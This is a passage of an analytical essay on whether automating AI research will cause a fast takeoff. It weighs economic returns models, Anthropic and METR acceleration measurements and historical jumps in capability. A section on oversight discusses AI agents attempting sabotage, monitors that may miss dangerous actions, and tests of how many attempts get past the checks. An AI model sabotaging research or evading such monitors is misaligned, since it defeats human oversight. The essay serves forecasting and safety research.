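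This is close to Greenblatt's forecast, and it avoids the absurd result of infinite growth. But the ten orders of magnitude are a guess, and the calculation doesn't account for a possible shortage of experiments. Software progress will also use up some of the room for improvement before full automation arrives. Davidson's work isn't independent support for Chan and colleagues, because he is one of them. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of *r*, the study of σ and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. A small group of researchers has produced most of the evidence, largely using data from the same few companies and years.

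### What each position needs

Greenblatt's forecast does not require an explosion in the economists' sense. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at the normal pace, the first would take about a week at the starting pace he forecasts. Progress would reach his five to six orders of magnitude in the first year if each later doubling took about 10 to 13% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* between 0.85 and 0.9.

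The table shows how much progress the first year would bring at other values of *r*, given the same fast start and after allowing for limited chips. It uses Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute normally grows about fifteenfold a year.

| *r* with chips nearly fixed | Software gain in the first year | Ordinary years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 20-fold | about 1 |
| 0.63 | about 300-fold | about 2 |
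| 0.87 | about 400,000-fold | nearly 5 |
| 1.2 | unlimited after about two months | the model breaks down |

Allowing for a fixed supply of computing power reduces Ho and Whitfill's range for *r* to between 0.4 and 0.63. For *r* to be 0.87 after the same reduction, its original value would have to be about 2.6, which is within the interval for language models but well above the central estimate. Redwood's forecast therefore holds only if returns are unusually high or AIs keep finding ways to learn more from the same chips.

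It also needs the fast start. If σ is below 1 and labour and experiments begin with equal weight, a twentyfold speed-up is possible only when σ is at least 0.81. If σ is 1 and labour has a third of the weight, the company needs about 8,000 times as much research labour for the same speed-up, or 20 million researchers at a company that now has 2,500, which happens to match the central estimate by Chan and colleagues.

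The climb could be as short as MIRI considers likely if it followed a twentyfold speed-up, since an *r* only slightly above 1 would then be enough to complete it in months. Without an initial speed-up, *r* would have to be above 3 for the climb to take less than a year, and 3 is near the top of even the most favourable interval. In both cases, labour would have to replace experiments almost without limit, or experiments would have to get cheaper as fast as AI labour did.

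Progress would stall near the level of the best experts only if *r* were below 1 and the initial speed-up were also small. At *r* = 0.7, a company that started 20 times faster would still make about two and a half years of progress in the first year. A σ close to zero would keep the initial speed-up small, and the best evidence for a σ that low is Whitfill and Wu's estimate from full-scale experiments.

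## What has been measured inside AI companies, and what has not

Greenblatt expects AI progress to run about 20 times faster than normal once AIs can do all the research. No company has reached that point, but AIs already do much of the work at the leading ones, so some acceleration should show up by now. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic and its staff have also reported speed-ups of 8, 12 and 52 times, which differ mostly because they measure different things.

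### Code, experiments and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to its main codebase in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

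The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The test does show rapid improvement at work with a fixed goal and an automatic score, where both Greenblatt and his critics expect AIs to improve fastest.

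Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the two choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An AI that made every decision would therefore avoid some human mistakes and add its own, and the net effect would depend on how often each kind of moment comes up.

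Reports from staff are much less reliable. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them quickly in informal polls. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

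### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AIs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.

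By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

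The share of the work done by Claude has risen steeply, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with most of the rest, so the true effect could be larger, but the index doesn't show by how much. Epoch AI also points out that nobody knows which tasks must be automated before AI progress accelerates sharply. Some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, might become unnecessary once AIs do the research.

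According to the same post, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) working at any one time in August, on just one internal platform. Greenblatt imagined 20,000 very fast AI researchers at full automation. Companies therefore have enough copies, but each copy still gets too little done without a person.

### Where people still step in

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, so a high success rate can include a lot of human help. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some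 of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, whereas one would expect them to rise if each model were making the next one rapidly better at research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could manage a whole research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different company's model and got a similar outcome.

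Two projects are too few to establish how often AIs fail, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy. Chan and colleagues mention a more encouraging case, in which an automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Still, the AIs failed at the kinds of work Patel and Narayanan would expect. AIs now do most of the programming, but they have more trouble deciding what is worth doing and judging whether a result is good.

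Anthropic replies that progress in AI seldom depends on a brilliant idea. Researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never acquired good judgement, people could choose directions and leave the rest to it. This is a reasonable argument for a speed-up, but it still relies on people, so it isn't an argument for the rise in capability that MIRI and Redwood expect after full automation.

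### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 5 of which go into making the training code run faster. An AI that does this task 3 times as fast cuts the project to 96.7 hours, and one that does it 52 times as fast cuts it to 95.1 hours. The second AI saves only about an hour and a half more than the first. Even if the task took up 50 of the 100 hours, a 52-fold speed-up would not quite halve the total.

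Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, and staff have more new ideas than they can pursue.

The example assumes that a project needs as much code as before. In practice, when code becomes cheap, researchers use more of it, for instance to run analyses they would once have skipped. Thomas Kwa of METR used this to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold rise in code has helped its researchers. The model in Kwa (2026), which he presents as his own opinion and not METR's, is

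research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *β* at one half, eight times as much code and no help with anything else, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

He considers projects that need code and other work in fixed proportions, like the 100-hour project. If coding took half of researchers' time and then took none, they could do at most twice as many projects, and so would write at most twice as much code. But Anthropic's staff write eight times as much. Either the extra code is useful work that people used to leave undone, or much of it is worth very little.

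Kwa's estimate barely changes when he varies how easily code can replace other work, ranging from 2.75 to 2.91 over the values he considers most plausible. It depends much more on how valuable the code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AIs may also write longer programs to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, though this figure came from only ten people. If the same is true at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. His best guess is around 2.5.

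This is still only the gain in human research labour, and AI progress also depends on computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as being as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster, and warns that this may not make progress five times faster. Kwa quotes a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ho and Whitfill's cost shares would give labour an exponent of only about one third. The table compares the effects of these two exponents when computing power stays the same.

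| Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of progress, labour weighted 0.55 | Speed-up of progress, labour weighted one third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 230 times | 20 times | 6 times |

An eightfold rise in code can therefore mean progress is less than twice as fast. The last row shows how far companies are from Greenblatt's starting point. Under his weights, progress twenty times as fast needs about 230 times as much effective research labour. Nothing in Anthropic's data is close to that, including the highest figures its staff reported.

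### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. In April 2026, it wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview (a company's document on a new model's abilities and risks) that it was "well short of" this threshold, and that most of the acceleration was in engineering, not research judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but still not twice as fast. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, again reported no sustained doubling due to AI.

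Tom's Hardware pointed out in its coverage of *When AI builds itself* that Anthropic had published no breakdown of how much of its recent progress came from AI's help and how much from extra chips, more data and human research. METR tried to provide one in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed the company's staff.

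METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of error, METR put the speed-up at about 2, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without those models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the underlying pace had not changed. The Haiku 5.5 system card had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest models.

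According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4 over the whole confidence interval. Anthropic could therefore say that AI had not doubled its pace while headlines said that its pace had doubled, although the two claims are only narrowly compatible. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reads the threshold differently from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz quotes her as thinking that the company has already crossed it. METR also said, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the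 acceleration.

Kwa's quite different approach gives some support for 1.7. On Greenblatt's weights, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast when research labour is about 2.7 times as productive, which is close to what Kwa inferred from lines of code in July. A twelvefold gain in productivity would have made progress nearly four times as fast. The agreement is loose, because Kwa compared Anthropic with a time before it had useful AI tools, while METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. Still, the agreement suggests that the staff reports are several times too high.

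METR's measure also has weaknesses. The index consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, and AIs improve faster on these than on messier work. Progress in the baseline period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look bigger than it was. And outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic plans to publish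 its own analysis.

The acceleration surprised Redwood as well as some of METR's staff. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That fits his private estimate earlier in the year that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive, which his formula converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. If METR is right, AIs are speeding up research sooner than he expected. That would support his view that the acceleration begins well before full automation, but it would also shorten the period in which he hopes to use AIs that are not yet overwhelmingly superhuman.

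METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, which is the important finding for someone who expects a stall. But computing power is still growing, roughly tripling every year by Kwa's figure, so Anthropic's experience doesn't show what AI labour could achieve with a nearly fixed stock of chips, which is what a software intelligence explosion requires. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these limits changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

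Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they relied on the kind of staff reports that METR distrusts. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### Indicators that would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed fourteen indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Companies already publish some data on a few of them, such as test scores and staff surveys. Several of the others would be more directly relevant to the disagreement.

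One useful measure is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. If this fall didn't speed up as AIs did more and more of the research, that would be good evidence for a stall. If it did speed up, both MIRI and Redwood would have more reason to expect a fast climb, and the timing would help to decide between their views. Several years of gradual acceleration before full automation would favour Redwood's view, while little change until AIs reached some threshold, followed by a sudden surge, would favour MIRI's.

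Another is a comparison of people, AIs, and people working with AIs on the same research tasks. If AIs did better alone than with human help across the whole range of tasks, full automation would be close. If mixed teams kept doing best for years, Redwood could count on a long period in which AIs are very useful but still need people. If people were still needed only to choose what to study, Narayanan's doubts about creativity would look well founded. Such studies are expensive and getting harder to run. Kwa reports that METR could no longer run a randomised trial of programmers with and without AI, because the programmers were too reluctant to work without it.

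Companies could learn a lot with less effort by recording how researchers spend their time. If AI saved researchers time but they spent it waiting for experiments, computing power would be the likely limit, and progress would be more likely to stall even after full automation. If they spent it checking AI's work, the limit would be human review, which AIs good enough to work unchecked could remove. The same records would test Kwa's estimate. In his model, Anthropic's staff should now spend about 17% of their time on coding if code is a poor substitute for other research work, and about 83% if it is a good one.

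The number of researchers a company employs matters because Greenblatt defines full automation by how few it would still need. If that number fell steadily while the company's progress was still accelerating, it would show that the company was approaching full automation gradually. A company that kept hiring researchers as its AIs improved would presumably still need them, but it might just have money to spend, so headcount would need to be reported alongside other measurements.

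For the economic argument, the most valuable data would be on how companies divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say that good estimates of the returns to research effort, *r*, require this breakdown. If a company moved chips from experiments to AI researchers and progress continued to accelerate, that would indicate that AI labour can make up for the lost experiments, as Greenblatt's forecast and the faster versions of MIRI's require. If companies soon moved the chips back, that would suggest a stall. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a simpler indicator, the share of spending that goes on computing power, but it would be harder to interpret because chips both run experiments and do the work of researchers.

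Other indicators concern oversight: how many sabotage attempts a company's checks catch in tests, how many flaws in AI-generated work get past review, how often AIs actually try to subvert research, and which decisions AIs can make without human approval. These would show whether people can safely use the AIs they have as capabilities increase, though not how fast that increase is. Redwood's hopes depend on the checks working as the amount of AI labour grows. If more sabotage got past them with each new model, that would support MIRI's pessimism about this period.

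Anthropic's September figures show why the test is necessary. Its automatic monitor examined more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them reach a person. The low numbers could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitors miss most of the dangerous things they do. Instructing some agents to attempt sabotage, and counting how many attempts the monitors catch, would help distinguish between these explanations. It would not show how often agents attempt sabotage on their own.

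Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of these figures, to officials and outside auditors if not to the public. Existing rules either don't properly cover AIs that companies use internally or don't say which indicators to report. Confidential reporting would answer part of McCandlish's objection, since competitors would not see the details.

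### Taking computing power away

Better records would still not easily separate the effect of chips from the effect of researchers, because companies have increased both at the same time. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI have therefore called for experiments in which a company cuts some researchers' computing power, or the labour on a project, and observes the effect.

Removing chips is informative because it raises the number of researchers per chip, as automation does by in effect adding researchers. A team that keeps all its researchers but loses nine-tenths of its computing power has ten times as many researchers per chip as before. A company with ten times the team's researchers and the original number of chips has the same ratio, but ten times as much of both. If research has constant returns to scale (so that doubling both researchers and chips doubles the pace), the company works exactly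 ten times as fast as the team with fewer chips.

If the team's pace in the experiment fell to 10% of what it was, the larger company would be working at ten times 10%, which is the original pace, so the extra researchers would have added nothing. This would favour a stall. If the pace fell only to about 35%, as Greenblatt's weights predict, ten times the researchers would make research 3.5 times as fast. With labour weighted at one third, the pace would fall to about 22%, and ten times the researchers would make research 2.2 times as fast. A pace that stayed well above 35% would favour a climb even faster than Greenblatt's formula implies.

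A useful check would be to cut a team's researchers by nine-tenths and keep its chips. On Greenblatt's weights, the team should then work at about 28% of its old pace. If it hardly slowed down, researchers had not been its bottleneck, and adding a large number of AI researchers would probably not help much.

The company would need a measurable goal, such as reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a given score. It would also have to give the team time to adapt, since people used to plentiful chips may at first waste the few they have left. The larger difficulty is the one Whitfill and Wu raised about small experiments. Because of it, the company would need to try the team's discoveries in a big training run before counting them. A tenfold cut would also test only a tenfold imbalance, and after full automation the imbalance could be a thousandfold or more. Researchers who cope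 well with a tenth of their chips might get almost nothing done with a thousandth.

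## Whether progress past human experts would be gradual or sudden

The most specific argument about sudden progress took place in 2025, over a claim in MIRI's *The Problem*. *The Problem* says that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or "very soon" afterwards. Greenblatt listed apparent counterexamples: chess, Go, mathematics, essays, computer code, buying things online and recognising whether a picture contains a dog. He presumed that "very soon" didn't mean within ten years.

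The defender of the essay who conceded that its wording was hyperbolic also estimated how long AIs had stayed near human level in several fields, and the estimates mostly favoured Greenblatt. Computers could play chess about as well as people in the mid-1960s but took around 40 years to become seriously superhuman. Go programs played reasonably well by 2009, eight years before DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero far surpassed every human player. In image recognition the gap was about five years. AIs had been writing essays and code since about 2020, and in 2025 they were still roughly comparable with people.

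These gaps all start when a program could first do the task. Progress from moderately to wildly superhuman AI starts later, with an AI that already beats the top experts, so the table adds a middle stage. This stage is IBM's Deep Blue beating world champion Garry Kasparov for chess, AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol for Go, and the first networks that made about as few mistakes as a skilled person for images.

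| | Could do it at all | Matched the best or most skilled people | Far beyond them | Length of the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | mid-1960s | 1997 | about 2005 | about 8 years |
| Go | 2009 | 2016 | 2017 | 1 to 2 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2014 or 2015 | about 2017 | 2 to 3 years |

The last stage is much shorter than the whole, which supports MIRI's view. Human researchers also did all of this work. If research ran five times faster, as Greenblatt expects after full automation, the same stages would take between a few months and a year and a half. But research is much harder to score than a game of Go, so these three narrow tasks are at best a rough guide to how it would progress.

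MIRI gives a similar account of Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Greenblatt thought it was cherry-picking to count only professional-level play as playing Go "at all". He was right about that sentence, but the professional level is the better starting point for asking what happens after AI catches up with experts.

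### Sudden replacement

The defender also argued that machines can take over a job from people suddenly. Suppose a company wants to sort pictures with fewer than 10% errors, and skilled people make about 5%. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, made too many errors, so the company couldn't have used AI for the job at all. Two or three years later, newer networks were accurate enough. They were immediately faster and cheaper than people, and they never got tired or bored. Go programs likewise went from being too weak to practise against to being better practice partners than any human. The defender considered chess an outlier, because simple search let early computers play passably long before they played well.

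This is a fair description of how automation often feels to the people it affects. But the network that took over the sorting was only somewhat more accurate than the one before it, and the sudden change was in who did the work. The same could happen in AI research. In Greenblatt's picture of full automation, a company gets the equivalent of a million researchers from AIs that are slightly less skilled than the best people. Research might then speed up a great deal within months, even though no single AI was much smarter than its predecessor.

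After some argument, the defender leaned further towards rewriting MIRI's sentence, but MIRI's website still had the original wording in July 2026. Elsewhere in the essay, the two published versions differ by one word. On its website, MIRI wrote that AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before surpassing human abilities, while in the LessWrong version it wrote "vastly surpassing". Only the LessWrong wording describes a capability jump, because an AI that passes the best humans quickly might then improve slowly.

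### Abrupt scores and a steady index

Some recent test results look very sudden. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best AI solved about 5% of them when Epoch released the set in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated. (Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in the meantime and reduced the set from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.)

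Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. This test puts an AI into unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that leading models scored at most 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose much more evenly over the same period. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress on the index did speed up once, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but the score didn't jump suddenly.

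The abrupt scores and the steady index are compatible because a test has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose steady progress triples an AI's odds of solving a typical puzzle every month. An AI that starts at 0.5% has odds of 1 to 199. Its score then rises as follows:

| Months of steady progress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% | 79% | 92% |

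The score barely changes for two months and then rises quickly, although the AI improves by the same proportion every month. The real scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed close to this path, at 30% after four months and 63% after a little over five. They show that a rise from almost nothing to a majority of the points within half a year doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, although three scores from models by two companies can't establish that the underlying progress was steady.

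An index avoids much of this problem by putting tests of very different difficulty on one scale. When AIs reach the top of an easy test, their scores on a harder one are starting to rise. The steady index is therefore better evidence about the size of each step than any single test, and so far no step looks like a capability jump.

It would be a mistake to rely on the index too heavily, though. An average over many tests can hide a leap in one ability, and research judgement, which matters most for getting from moderately to overwhelmingly superhuman AI, is hard to test. A point on the scale also has no fixed practical value, so a fifteen-point gain above the level of the best experts might change far more than a fifteen-point gain below it did. Once AIs pass every test in the index, it can't distinguish a moderately superhuman system from an overwhelmingly superhuman one.

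Two differences could explain why the even rise also seems to conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. METR counted unreleased models, which a public index can't include. Its finding also covers only one company, which can speed up by catching up with the others while the best models overall keep improving at the same pace. METR's finding, too, describes a change in the rate of improvement.

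One result from September is harder to fit into a gradual picture. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with different software around it, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. On the steady path in the table, a gain of that size would take almost six months. A commenter under the LessWrong question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* had imagined something similar on a larger scale, suggesting that today's language models might be 99% of the way to superintelligence and lack only a few additions, such as running constantly and keeping long-term memories. Such a model wouldn't get smarter overnight, but it might suddenly start working tirelessly towards its goals.

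The person who posed the question answered that a confident prediction of disaster requires a leap to be very likely, not just possible. Companies have also spent years building memory and longer-running agents, so they have already gained part of the benefit of such additions. Still, changing the software around a model requires no new training run, and a company could make several such changes in a week.

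### Longer and longer tasks

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by other groups put the doubling time closer to four months.

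This growth is very fast but has been fairly regular. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, roughly double the figure for Opus 4.5 from a few months earlier. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours". METR says its tasks can't reliably measure much beyond that, and it didn't consider its June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

The time horizons are therefore evidence for gradual progress up to early 2026, but they provide almost no evidence about the period since. If a later model's time horizon had jumped from two days to two months, the existing tasks could not have shown the jump. They also wouldn't show whether an AI could run a research project that takes people a year.

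### Jumps in other technologies

Most technologies improve without large jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, proposes measuring a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier trend's rate, a single advance delivered at once. Chess ratings, for example, jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases, in any technology, of a jump larger than about ten years on a measure that people cared about, though it knew of several other likely ones and had not finished looking.

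AI Impacts excluded measures that start from zero. Going from no Xootr scooters to one is an infinite increase, but not an important one. New inventions can also start high on unimportant measures. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, with no smaller ones before it. AI Impacts argues that this rarely happens with things that matter, because people have usually been pursuing the same end by other means. An AI that suddenly revolutionised the economy would also cause a jump in something people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

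Greenblatt's forecast of four or five years of progress in one year contains no large jump by this standard. If a company trained five successive models in that year, each would be about one year of ordinary progress ahead of the last. Even if the whole gain came in one model, it would be half the size of the jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare. Yet that gain might still take AI from expert level to far beyond human control, because AI can improve a great deal in five years.

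*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who also separates speed from suddenness. He thinks AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, but sees no good argument for highly discontinuous progress on the way. He expects each model to improve on the one before. He complains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* skips the period between current models and strong superintelligence.

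AI Impacts considered several reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that developers could copy the first AGI, or human-level general AI, many times as soon as it existed. But copying can only magnify a jump that has another cause. Companies can copy any software, yet software rarely causes a jump, because many copies of something slightly worse are usually running already, as when a new audio player replaces an older one. The same will be true of AI researchers if they improve gradually, since a company with 20,000 excellent ones will previously have had a great many mediocre ones.

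Uneven skills are a better reason to expect a sudden change. A driverless car must handle every situation before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. MIRI also expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. If judgement is the last research skill AIs acquire, the first AI to match the best researchers overall will already be well beyond them at programming. The last improvement would also speed up research more than its size suggests, because the tasks left to people limit the pace of all the rest.

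AI Impacts answers that uneven skills are common whenever one kind of system replaces another, and that a new technology can usually work alongside people first. AI companies now use AI this way. As AIs take over more of the work, progress can speed up in stages. It would be sudden only if AIs took over the last few tasks all at once.

AI Impacts also considered an intelligence explosion, which it didn't count as a strict discontinuity because each step is only slightly faster than the last. It noted that feedback loops are common and seldom come to dominate the world, but said the argument for an intelligence explosion would be strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Some of the economists' models now do, although they depend on disputed estimates. AI Impacts remained unconvinced that AI would be an exception but called this an open question. Its survey covered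 technologies developed by people, so it can't show how smoothly technology would progress if AIs developed it.

### A brain in a box

The strongest case for a sudden jump assumes a new kind of AI. AI Impacts said it would expect a jump if there were good reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps. AlphaGo Zero supports this view. MIRI points out that it went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human in three days, without seeing any human games. The method was quite simple, and once DeepMind had it, a single training run was enough to cover the entire human range.

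In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that general intelligence could arrive in much the same way. Byrnes, whom Liron introduces in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* as a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, speaks for neither MIRI nor Redwood. "Foom" is an old nickname for a very fast takeoff, in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes says most safety researchers today consider this scenario extraordinarily unlikely or already falsified, but his own view is much closer to it than theirs.

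Byrnes has in mind a future kind of AI that learns more like a human brain. He thinks the brain's abilities come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers could reproduce in a computer. He guesses that once such an AI did anything that looked impressive and close to general intelligence, developers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario forecast, which by his reading puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

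Thirty person-years is very little work. A hundred researchers could do it in less than four months. The workforce Greenblatt imagines at full automation would do it in about 15 minutes, although training and testing the new system would take longer.

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but he expects nobody to be impressed by it during that period. This is his reply to the obvious objection that people would have time to see it improve. He argues that many parts of the brain do essential work, and that an AI missing any one of them would be neither impressive nor superintelligent. On this view, most of the research happens while the system is still a toy, and it becomes impressive only when the work is nearly finished.

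He also expects researchers to make the algorithms run efficiently on existing chips during that toy stage. If so, the first impressive version wouldn't need a huge data centre, and limits on computing power would do little to slow the last few improvements. He has suggested that one chip or less might eventually be enough to run the equivalent of one person.

One commenter replied that an algorithm can have a simple core and still take a long time to find. For example, a page is enough to describe each of the main ingredients of language models, yet it took about five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT. Language models also contradict the idea that an AI is impressive only when its developers are almost done. GPT-3 impressed many people in 2020, and researchers have since put many thousands of person-years into its successors without making them wildly superhuman. Byrnes can consistently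 answer that he is talking about a different kind of AI, but then the best-documented path to general AI provides no support for his estimate.

AlphaGo Zero is also a weaker precedent for sudden progress than its three days of training make it seem. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had already beaten the best human players, so those three days did not take the world's best Go AI from novice to superhuman. Go programs can easily play millions of games and get a definite result from each, but most real problems don't allow that.

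### Blending the old and the new

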